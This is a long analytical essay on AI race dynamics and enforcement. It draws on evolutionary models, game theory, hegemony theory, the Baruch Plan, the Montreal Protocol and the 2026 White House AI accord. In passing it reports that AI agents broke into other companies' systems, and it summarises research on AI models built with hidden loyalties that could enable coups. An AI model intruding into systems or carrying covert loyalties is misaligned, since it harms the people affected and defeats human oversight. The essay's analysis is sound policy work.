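An unlinked gene that stops a driver gains from its first copy onwards, because its copies end up in healthier offspring. The equations of Han and colleagues can be used to check whether the same is true of a developer that sanctions unsafe rivals. The table gives payoffs per round, using values from their papers: an unsafe speed of 1.5, a disaster risk of 0.6, a race of 100 steps, a prize of 10,000, a market worth 4 in each round and a safety cost of 1. The sanctions are strong enough to stop both sides completely.

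| Developer | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival | Against a sanctioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, never sanctions | 51 | 0.6 | 51 |
| Unsafe | 61 | 31 | 0 |
| Safe, sanctions unsafe rivals | 51 | −1 | 51 |

Sanctioning gives the sanctioner no direct gain. It cuts the unsafe developer's payoff from 61 to 0, which makes unsafe development less attractive to imitate. A lone sanctioner among unsafe developers gets −1, while they get 31 from one another. Sanctioners do better than unsafe developers only once they make up about 38% of the population, whereas a suppressor gene needs no such threshold.

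This changes when sanctioning slows the sanctioner only slightly. If a sanctioner slows itself from 1 to 0.9 and its rival from 1.5 to 0.8, it wins the whole prize and gets about 91 per round. Sanctioning would then spread from a single developer, but the sanctioner would profit just as much if unsafe development were harmless. Such a sanctioner resembles the yeast suppressor *wtf18-2*, which partly takes the driver's place. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might slow its rivals for selfish reasons, for instance through cyberattacks, but leave such cases out of their model.

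### Second-order free riding

Second-order free riding means letting others punish rule-breakers while sharing the benefit. Suppose ten states would each lose 100 in an AI disaster. Any state can impose sanctions that lower the chance of disaster by one percentage point, at a cost of 3 to itself. Each state's sanctions are worth 1 to every state, or 10 in total, but the state that imposes them loses a net 2. If all ten impose sanctions, each gains 7. If only nine do, those nine gain 6 each and the tenth gains 9. Every state would therefore prefer to leave sanctions to the others, and if each follows its own interest, none imposes them.

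The table above shows this problem on a small scale. Against an unsafe rival, a safe developer that never sanctions gets 0.6, while one that sanctions gets −1. Once no unsafe developers remain, both kinds of safe developer do equally well, so those that never sanction can replace the sanctioners by chance, and unsafe development can then return. Rewards are even more vulnerable, because a safe developer that accepts rewards without giving any always does better than one that gives them.

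Genes avoid the problem because selection favors a suppressor over the ordinary variants that benefit without suppressing drive. No such process replaces states that fail to impose sanctions. Even among genes, though, selection eliminates a suppressor that reduces its carriers' fitness too much, even if the whole population would benefit from it.

Punishing those who fail to punish is a possible remedy. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) tests enforcement of this general kind in simulated populations of AI agents that must trade with one another. Agents with simple altruism towards humans quickly lost out to selfish mutants. Enforcement against selfish agents preserved the altruism for longer, and recursive enforcement preserved it for longer still. Both eventually failed, and recursive enforcement collapsed more steeply once selfish agents had gained a foothold. The simulated agents are not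 states, but the result gives reason to doubt that another layer of punishment would solve the problem permanently.

### Whether one suppressor is enough

One copy of a good suppressor silences the driver in its carrier, and inheritance then spreads the suppressor through the population. A developer that takes full precautions restrains only itself. In the example with two teams, if one raises its safety from 0.5 to 1 and the other stays at 0.5, the careful team wins only one race in eight. Its expected payoff falls from 0.25 to 0.125, and the risk of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%.

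If the rival knows about and believes the commitment, it has less need to cut corners, and its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82. The risk falls to about 12%, and the careful team's expected payoff rises to 0.33, more than it got by racing. A binding pledge can therefore serve a developer's own interest when there is only one rival.

This does not work with five teams, which all choose q = 0.2 in the same conditions. A team that took full precautions would almost never win, and even if the other four adjusted, the risk would fall only from 80% to about 75%. Anthropic's argument that one developer cannot lower the overall risk much by pausing fits a five-team race better than a two-team race. Anthropic also argues that a pause could make the world less safe because safety research and influence would be lost, but the model leaves out both.

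The real number of competitors depends on who counts as one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most were presumably far from the frontier, but one capable program that ignored the rules could undo the restraint of the others.

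Voluntary restraint can still spread. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish such frameworks. These frameworks mainly cover how to assess and manage risk, and they burden developers much less than a promise to stop would.

A coalition's power to restrain others depends on its combined strength in a way that a gene's does not. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, cites conflict within genomes as one example of parts working against a larger system. He proposes that cooperating AIs band together against selfish ones, as human groups do against would-be tyrants, and warns that this fails if one agent is stronger than the rest combined. In a genome, by contrast, a single small gene can silence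 a driver that spans much of a chromosome.

### The price of restraint

Silencing a gene with small RNAs probably burdens a cell very little, although biologists have few measurements. For an AI developer, the burden of restraint includes whatever it loses by falling behind, which grows with the value of winning. The burden also depends on the safeguard. Anthropic says that it introduced its protections against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons alone and at reasonable cost. But it cites a RAND report that describes the strictest level of security against theft as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

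Some distortions are too mild for selection to favor suppressing them, and the race models have a similar threshold. With an unsafe speed of 1.5 and a disaster risk of 0.2, two unsafe developers get about 62 each per round, compared with 51 each for two safe ones. The developers therefore lose more from restraint than they gain from the lower risk. Outsiders who would suffer in a disaster might reasonably set the threshold elsewhere.

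Carriers of a harmful driver leave fewer offspring, so selection works without anyone estimating the harm. Developers and governments have to decide based on forecasts. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. When the harm is this uncertain, the parties can disagree in good faith about whether the benefits of restraint outweigh its drawbacks.

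### Whether the parties share one fate

Most of the genes in an organism depend on the same body to reproduce. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) applies this idea of shared dependence to AI by drawing on major evolutionary transitions, in which independent units combine into a larger one, as cells did in animals. It argues that when the units' success depends on the collective, selection often favors cooperation and ways to suppress or channel conflict. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) treats AI agents inside companies as units under selection, and proposes that the economist Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources could help keep the agents aligned.

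Developers and states only partly share a fate. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, every team gets 0 after a disaster, but after a success the winner gets more than the others whenever enmity is above zero. Halving the enmity between the two ignorant teams removes the risk. Rivals that merged or shared their gains would therefore have much less reason to race, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend trust-building and joint projects to reduce enmity.

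Preventing an AI disaster that would harm every state equally gives no state an advantage over the rest, just as a benefit to the whole population does not help a suppressor spread. Selection also works on many individuals over many generations, and a worldwide disaster would leave no unaffected population to take over. States would therefore have to foresee the disaster and cooperate to prevent it.

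### Time to respond

Suppression can succeed even when it arrives very late, as it did for the Samoan butterflies after at least a century. An AI disaster that people could not recover from would leave no chance for a late response.

Racing also leaves less time to prepare for each level of capability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a model by Joseph Carlsmith in which development is safe only while a developer's capabilities stay below the level it knows how to handle. If safety researchers make steady progress, and developers reach the next level of capability in two years instead of five, the researchers will have made two-fifths as much progress by then. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing therefore reduces the expected progress in safety at every level of capability.

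Secrecy delays the response of rivals too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model in which AI research creates a common risk of disaster, rivals can see a firm's internal capabilities only after a lag. A longer lag makes cheating more attractive, because a firm that breaks an agreement to slow down can build a larger lead before the others react. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, racing itself probably encourages secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams ignorant of one another's capabilities take fewer risks, but they also warned that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. The benefit of ignorance therefore applies to a race without an agreement, since members of an agreement need to know whether the others are keeping to it.

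Foresight is the main advantage that people have over genes. A suppressor cannot spread before there is a driver to suppress, but governments can act on a danger before it causes harm. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that regulators should do this for AI systems that could copy themselves and evolve, acting on the worst outcome that experts consider plausible without waiting for certainty. The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution of such systems would be dangerous but thinks that Müller and colleagues overstate how close it is.

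Acting early requires agreement on when to act. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators cannot apply the advice of Müller and colleagues without measurable criteria for when an AI system has become able to evolve. Anthropic intended its first policy to use measurable criteria, but still found that its models could approach a threshold without anyone being able to say whether they had crossed it.

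## A single dominant enforcer against AI racing

A state or body that could impose restraint on AI developers without their consent would not need everyone to agree on when to act. It would also not depend on others to share the work of punishing rule-breakers. The case for such a dominant enforcer has four premises:

1. Its stake in avoiding a disaster is so large that it gains from enforcement even if it bears the whole cost.
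2. It is powerful enough to make others comply.
3. It can act quickly, because it has nobody to negotiate with.
4. It would use its power to restrain the race, including its own part in it.

Scholars of international relations have long debated whether a dominant state would provide something that benefits everyone. An AI race makes this harder because the states and companies strong enough to enforce restraint are also competing in it.

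### Paying for enforcement alone

In the earlier example of ten states, no state gains by imposing sanctions, because they cost it 3 and are worth only 1 to it. Suppose one of the ten would lose 450 in a disaster instead of 100. Lowering the chance of disaster by one percentage point is worth 4.5 to that state, so it gains 1.5 by imposing sanctions even if nobody helps.

The economist Mancur Olson called such a group "privileged", meaning that at least one member gains from providing a common good even if it bears all the costs (Cohen 2008, *A Really Big Question*). The other nine states still leave the punishing to someone else, but this second-order free riding no longer prevents enforcement.

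A dominant state can also act sooner than a group that needs every party's consent, because each party has a reason to hold out for a larger share of the gains. Delay from such bargaining matters in an AI race, which shortens the time available to respond.

However, a state that pays only for what benefits itself will usually pay for too little. Suppose the first percentage point costs 3 and each further point costs 2 more than the last. The large state pays for the first point and stops, because the second costs 5 and is worth only 4.5 to it. All ten states together value each point at 13.5, so as a group they would gain from six points. The large state would go that far only if it made the others contribute or cared about their losses.

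### Is a dominant power necessary?

Hegemonic stability theory applies this reasoning to the world economy. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, summarise it as the claim that economic openness and stability are most likely when there is a single dominant state, or hegemon. Its founder, the economic historian Charles Kindleberger, argued in a 1973 book that the Great Depression was so severe because the world economy had no stabiliser. Britain could no longer do the job, and the United States was not yet willing to. He thought a stabiliser had to keep its markets open to imports, lend abroad during downturns and supply emergency finance in a crisis, even if other countries paid less than their share.

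Kindleberger's hegemon was benevolent. Political scientists such as Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner soon proposed a version in which the hegemon serves its own interests, for instance by threatening to cut off trade unless other states help pay for the common good. Such a hegemon might provide more of that good, but it might also use the same threats for other purposes.

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, argued that both versions depend on the assumptions that the issue at stake is a public good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they contribute to it, and that states cannot act collectively. He thought the first assumption limits the theory to a narrow range of cases and the second is probably false even there. With simple formal models, he showed that a dominant power's decline can leave states better off as a group and distribute the benefits more fairly.

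This could happen among the ten states if the large state's stake fell from 450 to 275 and another's rose from 100 to 275, with the total unchanged. Neither would then pay 3 on its own for a percentage point worth 2.75 to it. But together they value each point at 5.5, so they would gain by splitting the cost of 8 for the first two points. Each would pay 4 for a benefit of 5.5. The eight smaller states would each gain 2, compared with 1 when the large state acted alone.

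Neither state gains by dropping out if the other would then stop contributing too. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a group a k-group, meaning one small enough for each member to make its contribution conditional on the others'. But if the two states fail to agree, there is no enforcement at all. A dominant power's decline therefore raises the possible gain from cooperation and removes the guarantee of a minimum level of enforcement.

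Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal that cooperation can survive a hegemon's decline, but they considered his argument ill-founded and offered a different model to support the claim. Hausken and Plümper, in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, later modelled joint leadership as well as hegemony. Snidal's model is therefore not the only support for the conclusion that several states can sometimes replace a hegemon.

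The historical evidence does not support the strong version of the theory either. According to Cohen, Krasner's own study of trade found that concentrated power explained only three of the six periods he examined between 1820 and the 1970s. The economist Barry Eichengreen compared the creation, operation and collapse of three monetary systems and found evidence both for and against the theory. Cohen concludes that hegemony is neither necessary nor sufficient for stability.

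Scholars also misjudged whether the United States was still dominant. Its share of world output fell from a third in 1950 to less than a quarter 25 years later, and most specialists concluded that it was losing its hegemony. Much of that fall came from other countries recovering from the war, and most of the downward trends had levelled off by the end of the 1980s. Krasner later conceded the point, as did Robert Keohane, who had named the theory. AI capabilities are harder to observe than economic output, so a plan that depends on knowing who is ahead, and for how long, is open to the same mistake.

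### Singletons and decisive leads

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers the most general version of the idea for AI. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. He argues that a singleton could solve coordination problems, including dangerous arms races, that may be unsolvable among many independent powers.

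A singleton need not be a dominant enforcer in the sense used here. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic, and a moral code that nearly everyone follows because it is in their interest. His argument therefore supports coordinating the whole world by some means, not necessarily through one state.

He considers one state's decisive technological lead a plausible route to a singleton, since the leader could stop others from catching up. He also counts such a lead among the dangers that he thinks a singleton created beforehand could avert, because the leader might harm the rest of humanity or take enormous amounts of resources for itself.

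Later writers proposed that the United States or its allies seek such a lead. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy American lead would leave time to make AI safe, and that the United States should offer China a deal once it was clear who would win. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies gain an advantage in AI, partly by denying its adversaries advanced chips. The coalition would then offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it.

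Armstrong and colleagues' model supports part of this argument. When teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and teams consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1), a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.8, the risk is 20%.

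But the model assigns capabilities at random, so nobody has to race to get a lead. A state that cuts safety to get ahead might use up the margin it hoped to gain, and its rivals may speed up in response. *Against racing to AGI* also questions whether the winner could dominate the losers completely.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang raise a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for sole dominance before it succeeds, first by cyberattack and if necessary by striking its data centres. The threat might deter such a bid, but one that went ahead could lead to war. Bostrom had also warned that creating a singleton by force could be costly and risky if its opponents had significant power.

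The United States government had adopted much of the decisive-lead position by 2025, when its AI Action Plan made technological dominance a national goal. President Trump said more bluntly in September 2026 that "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Aschenbrenner and Amodei had presented a lead as a means to safety or to a later settlement, but Trump treated winning as the aim itself. He added that there would probably be no second place, which corresponds to the highest level of enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

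### Whether an enforcer would restrain itself

A partisan suppressor has a stake of its own in stopping a driver, and the rest of the genome benefits only as far as that stake happens to match its interest. An enforcer that also develops AI is in a similar position. The two-team race in which nobody knows any capability and each side regards the other's success as a disaster shows how far its interest departs from everyone else's. Suppose that one team can impose rules on the other:

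| Arrangement | Enforcer's expected payoff | Rival's expected payoff | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestrained race | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Both take full precautions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Only the rival must take full precautions | 0.54 | 0.33 | 12% |
| The enforcer stops the rival altogether | 1 | 0 | 0% |

If the rule binds only the rival, the enforcer is in the same position as the team in the earlier example whose opponent made a binding pledge. It cuts its safety a little and wins two thirds of the races. By exempting itself, it gains 0.04 over a rule that binds both teams. It gains far more by stopping the rival altogether, because it can then take every precaution and still be certain to win.

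Even a one-sided rule is much better than no rule for an outsider who cares only about avoiding a disaster. The rival also does better under the one-sided rule than in an unrestrained race, so it could rationally accept unfair restraint. But it would resist being stopped altogether, because that would leave it with nothing. If the enforcer cannot credibly promise to stop at safety rules, the rival may therefore resist those rules as it would resist exclusion.

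The table measures only the risk of accidents, so a world in which one team has permanently excluded the other counts as perfectly safe, regardless of what the winner does next.

A dominant enforcer's self-interest also has an advantage. In Veller's example, a suppressor that lowers its carriers' fitness by 1% can spread only if it is close to the driver's gene, where its own stake is large. Similarly, if enforcement against an AI race is costly, the only actors willing to do it may be those with something extra to gain. In the example of ten states, even a state with a stake of 100 will impose sanctions if they also win it 2.5 in business from its rivals.

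A dominant enforcer might impose the same sanctions if the danger were much smaller or did not exist. If it gained an extra 2.5 from its rivals' lost business and the sanctions cost it 2, for instance, it would profit even if they prevented nothing. Other states therefore can't infer from its actions that a threat is real. The controls that the United States introduced in October 2022 on exports of advanced chips to China illustrate the problem. They restricted a rival's access to computing power but placed no limit on American developers, so they affect the competition in the same way whether or not safety was a motive.

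A stronger test is whether the enforcer accepts rules that require it to give something up. It would have to let others inspect it, follow the same limits as they do, and lose the power to change those limits alone. But an enforcer that did this could no longer impose its will without the consent of others.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States faced a version of this problem in 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. On 14 June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the proposal, an international authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. Punishment for breaking the rules would be certain, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not use their veto to prevent it.

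The plan would also have restrained the United States, but only once the system of control was working. The United States would then stop making atomic bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its technical knowledge. Before that, it would keep its weapons while other states opened their territory to inspectors and gave up the chance to build their own.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with disarmament before controls. His treaty would have banned the production and use of atomic weapons and required states to destroy their stocks within three months. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto, which was its main protection in a Security Council where the United States had more allies. It treated the proposed inspections as interference in its affairs.

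At the end of December 1946 the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Soviet opposition then blocked it in the Security Council, and the plan had failed well before the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

A fairer order of steps might also have failed. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and he might have rejected any plan that opened Soviet territory to inspection. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, while the commission was discussing the plan.

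Still, the case counts against two premises of the argument for a dominant enforcer. The United States had a complete nuclear monopoly but could not use it to control its rival. Some people, including Bertrand Russell, thought it should threaten the Soviet Union with war to obtain international control, but no American government was prepared to do so. The United States was also willing, at least on paper, to restrain itself, but it wanted to do so last and asked the Soviet Union to trust it in the meantime. A state with a decisive lead in AI would probably want the same, and a rival would have the same reason to refuse.

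### What the enforcer could do afterwards

Unlike a suppressor gene, which has no effect once its driver is gone, a dominant enforcer would keep its power after it had ended the race. Bostrom describes the main risk of a singleton as putting all the eggs in one basket. When one state among many adopts a ruinous policy, its people may emigrate, other states may overtake it or intervene, and their success may inspire reform. None of these remedies is available if a bad government rules the whole world, and Bostrom thinks surveillance and other security technology might make such a government permanent. He suggests that a good singleton could reduce this risk by deliberately keeping different societies within it.

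AI could weaken the restraints inside the enforcing state as well. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Throughout history, someone who wanted to seize power illegally has needed soldiers, officials and other people to cooperate, and their refusal could defeat the attempt. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI systems able to replace these people would remove that check, even in established democracies. They describe three ways in which it could happen:

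- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally and would follow orders that humans would refuse.
- Someone with access to the development of these systems could build in a hidden loyalty, which might pass from one generation of models to the next.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is unusually good at planning, weapons design or cyberattacks.

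The heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials are best placed to use these methods. A dominant enforcer would probably bring these people closer together, since it would concentrate the strongest systems in one government or company and deny them to others. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers and governments make AI systems refuse to help with coups, check them for hidden loyalties and spread access to the most powerful capabilities among several institutions that can watch one another.

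Their argument is a forecast about systems more capable and more widely used than those of 2025, and nobody has yet observed such a coup. But it undermines the fourth premise even if the government that takes on the role is trustworthy, because a later leader or a disloyal insider could gain control of its power, and fewer people would be in a position to refuse.

### The United States in late 2026

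The United States is the most likely candidate for a dominant enforcer, since it has many of the leading AI developers. By late 2026 it had taken on only a small part of that role. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord followed reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems.

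The accord commits the companies to four kinds of oversight:

- controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to technical systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

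None of this is legally binding. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord neither sets up a government-appointed auditor nor requires a particular testing method, and the companies are to work out common standards among themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

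Companies that choose their own auditors have a reason to choose lenient ones, and the accord has no penalty for companies that break their word. It also has no provision for slowing development, so a company could meet every commitment and continue to race. The accord does suggest that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law over time, and such a law could correct the first two weaknesses.

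The same day, Trump signed an executive order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to make sure that the United States "continues to lead the World" in the technology (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The body responsible for following up the accord is therefore explicitly tasked with keeping its own country ahead.

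Trump's position on slowing down did not change over the following two months. In late November, Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* reported his argument that tighter restrictions could hold back AI development. In early December, the Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) said that he does not share the fear that AI could escape human control and that he says nobody can slow its development.

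The administration did add deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that task force members met the companies on 3 December. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they would introduce their controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to have their board committees meet to review compliance. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has met its commitments, though not whether its safeguards work.

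The United States today seems to lack the will to restrain the race more than the means, so in Kindleberger's terms it resembles the United States of 1929 more than the Britain of 1929. It could make the accord's commitments binding on companies within its borders. It would have much less power over Chinese developers, and a government that expects one winner and one loser has little reason to limit its own companies first.

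## A coalition of affected parties against AI racing

A coalition of affected parties consists of states, companies or other actors that bear the risks of an AI race and act together to restrain it. The case for trusting it more than a dominant enforcer has three premises:

1. Most parties lose from a race. Those with no chance of winning still bear part of the risk, and racing developers also harm one another.
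2. Members' private stakes differ and partly cancel. One state may want to protect its chip exports, another its software companies and another its military lead, but they share an interest in avoiding a disaster.
3. The rules also bind the strongest members, because the others would not accept them otherwise.

Voting can block rules that serve one state at the expense of the others. Suppose each of ten states favours a rule that benefits it by 2.5 and harms every other state by 0.5. Each of these rules would lose a vote by nine to one, while a safety rule that benefits every state by 1 would pass. A dominant enforcer could impose its favourite. But nine states could also outvote the tenth and pass a rule that takes 2.7 from it and gives each of them 0.3, so voting protects a state only when enough others share its interests.

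The premises describe what a coalition would want once it existed, but not how it could form. In the earlier example, ten states would each gain 7 if all of them imposed sanctions on unsafe developers. None does, because each state would lose 3 by imposing its own sanctions and get only 1 in benefit from them.

### How collective punishment can start

Most early models of punishment assume that punishers act alone, whatever others do. Rare punishers then lose payoff by punishing many free riders, gain little in return, and disappear. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) instead models punishers who coordinate. They first signal that they are willing to punish, which slightly lowers their payoff, and punish only if enough others signal too. The total payoff lost in punishing a free rider also falls as more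 punishers join in.

A punisher without allies therefore loses only the payoff it gives up to signal. Boyd and colleagues found that punishment could spread even when punishers were rare at first, and that it raised the group's average payoff. They chose values meant to fit early human groups, whose members knew one another, so the result shows that coordination can solve the problem of getting punishment started, but not that states would manage to coordinate.

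A conditional pledge would work similarly among the ten states. Suppose each signatory promises to impose sanctions once at least four states have signed. With three signatures, no one imposes sanctions. With four, each signatory gives up 3 and gains 4, for a net gain of 1. If one of the four withdraws, the sanctions stop and it loses that gain, so it has a reason to stay.

The other six states gain 4 each without contributing. A fifth signatory would lose 3 and gain only 1 by joining, so the coalition stays at four. Raising the threshold to ten would give every state 7, and any withdrawal would in principle end the sanctions. But if one state withdrew, the remaining nine would still gain 6 each by continuing the sanctions. A state could therefore leave, expecting the others to continue, and gain 9.

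### Paying for punishment in advance

Second-order free riding is also a problem for a coalition that has already formed. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compares two ways of organising punishment. Players can contribute to a joint project, exploit it, or stay out and take a fixed income. Peer punishers contribute and pay to fine each exploiter after the game. Pool punishers pay into a fund before the game starts, and the fund fines exploiters. Players tend to copy those who do better.

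When everyone contributes, nobody can distinguish peer punishers from players who would leave punishing to others, so the punishers can disappear by chance, as sanctioners can in Han and colleagues' model. With a punishment fund, players have to pay even when nobody breaks the rules, so everyone can see who has not paid.

Which system prevails depends on whether punishers also fine those who do not help to punish:

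| Whom punishers fine | System that prevails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only exploiters | Peer punishment | Cheaper, but less stable |
| Exploiters and those who do not pay for punishment | Pool punishment | More expensive, but more stable |

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this with people in a laboratory in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions* (2013). When players could also punish second-order free riders, they moved increasingly from peer to pool punishment. When they could not, peer punishment prevailed and cooperation was less stable.

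A permanent AI inspectorate that member states fund in advance would work like the pool. It would cost money even in years without violations, but if a state stopped paying or refused to admit inspectors, the others would know before a disaster occurred.

Both kinds of punishment emerge in these models only if players can stay out of the project, a condition that is harder to meet. *A Narrow Road to Cooperation* (Boyd and Mathew 2007) discusses an earlier model in which those who stay out neither contribute nor share in the benefits. They do better than members of a group full of exploiters, so exploiters lose ground, and punishers can then spread from small numbers. But no state can stay out of a worldwide disaster, and a coalition that prevents one cannot keep the benefit from outsiders. The mechanism could work for states only if membership also brought something that outsiders do not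 get.

### Why self-enforcing treaties tend to stay small

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties that no outside authority can enforce. Such a treaty lasts only if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He found that when many countries share a resource, these treaties can do little better than no cooperation at all, and that they tend to attract many members only when cooperation would bring little benefit.

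The ten-state example shows why. Each participating state again loses 3 by imposing sanctions, but the benefit to every state now varies. The stable coalition is the smallest one whose members gain from acting.

| Value of one state's sanctions to each state | Members | Gain per member | Gain per outsider | Total gain | Total gain if all ten took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 8 | 10 |
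| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 28 | 70 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 34 | 170 |

When sanctions are worth more, a smaller group of states can profit from imposing them, so more states can leave sanctioning to others. The coalition achieves 80% of the possible gain when that gain is small and 20% when it is large.

Letting states choose how much to restrain themselves does not help much. Suppose each unit of restraint benefits every state by 1, and a state loses half the square of the number of units it provides. An outsider provides one unit, and each member of a coalition of four provides four. With ten states, a member gets 14, but would get 15.5 by leaving, even though the other three would then provide only three units each. Under these assumptions, no more than three states can form a stable coalition, whether there are ten states or a hundred.

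In Barrett's second model, countries can respond to cheating repeatedly, but an agreement holds only if the others would not rather renegotiate and forgive the cheat. This is demanding because countries that punish a cheat by suspending their own restraint also harm themselves. When many countries are involved, the punishers would usually rather abandon a punishment severe enough to deter cheating.

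These results assume that countries are alike and that the treaty concerns only one issue. In later work, Barrett suggests that countries could avoid these results by linking participation to something else they value, such as trade.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators and spray cans. They damage the ozone layer, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In September 1987 governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol, which included two measures against free riding:

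- The treaty would take effect only after at least 11 states had ratified it, together accounting for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. It took effect on 1 January 1989.
- Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year. The treaty also provided for later restrictions on exports to non-members and on products containing CFCs. Outsiders that could show that they followed the rules anyway were exempt.

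The combination changes the calculation for the ten states. In the earlier case, sanctions cost 3 and are worth 1 to everyone. If members refuse to trade with outsiders, each broken trade relationship costs each side 0.5.

| Other states in the treaty | Payoff from staying out | Payoff from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | −2 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 7 |

A state benefits from joining once seven others have joined. A treaty that takes effect only with eight members therefore spares early signatories the loss they would suffer in a small coalition, and once it takes effect, every remaining state has a reason to join.

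If a single state stays out, each of the nine members also loses 0.5 by refusing to trade with it, and may be tempted to make an exception. But if states could leave without penalty, the coalition would shrink back to four, and each remaining member would get 1 instead of 5.5. The threat of a ban is credible to the extent that members understand this.

The results were far better than Barrett's model of treaties without trade measures would predict. The 1987 text required industrialised countries only to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s. Members then tightened it several times, and industrialised countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996. In 1990 members also set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol. Countries have since eliminated about 99% of the controlled substances relative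 to 1990 levels. In 2022 the treaty's scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

Compliance was imperfect. Scientists found that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 rose unexpectedly from about 2012, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after 2018, when the findings became public and the Chinese government acted against producers.

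It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the trade measures, because nearly every state joined before members had to use them. The United States also had strong reasons to act alone. Its government estimated in the late 1980s that cutting CFCs without other countries would cost about $21 billion and bring Americans more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths. The United States therefore resembled the large state that pays for sanctions by itself. DuPont, the biggest CFC producer, came to support international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the substitutes. The Montreal coalition was broad, but it also had a willing leader and, in DuPont, a company with a partisan stake.

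### Why AI is harder than ozone

A government that wanted to copy the Montreal Protocol for AI would face several differences:

- **No substitute.** Refrigerators work without CFCs. A developer that gives up its most capable models has nothing equivalent to sell.
- **Relative advantage.** Making CFCs gave no country power over another, whereas governments expect advanced AI to bring military and economic dominance. If a leading state values winning the race at 20 in the units of the example, a trade loss of 4.5 from staying outside a treaty will not change its mind.
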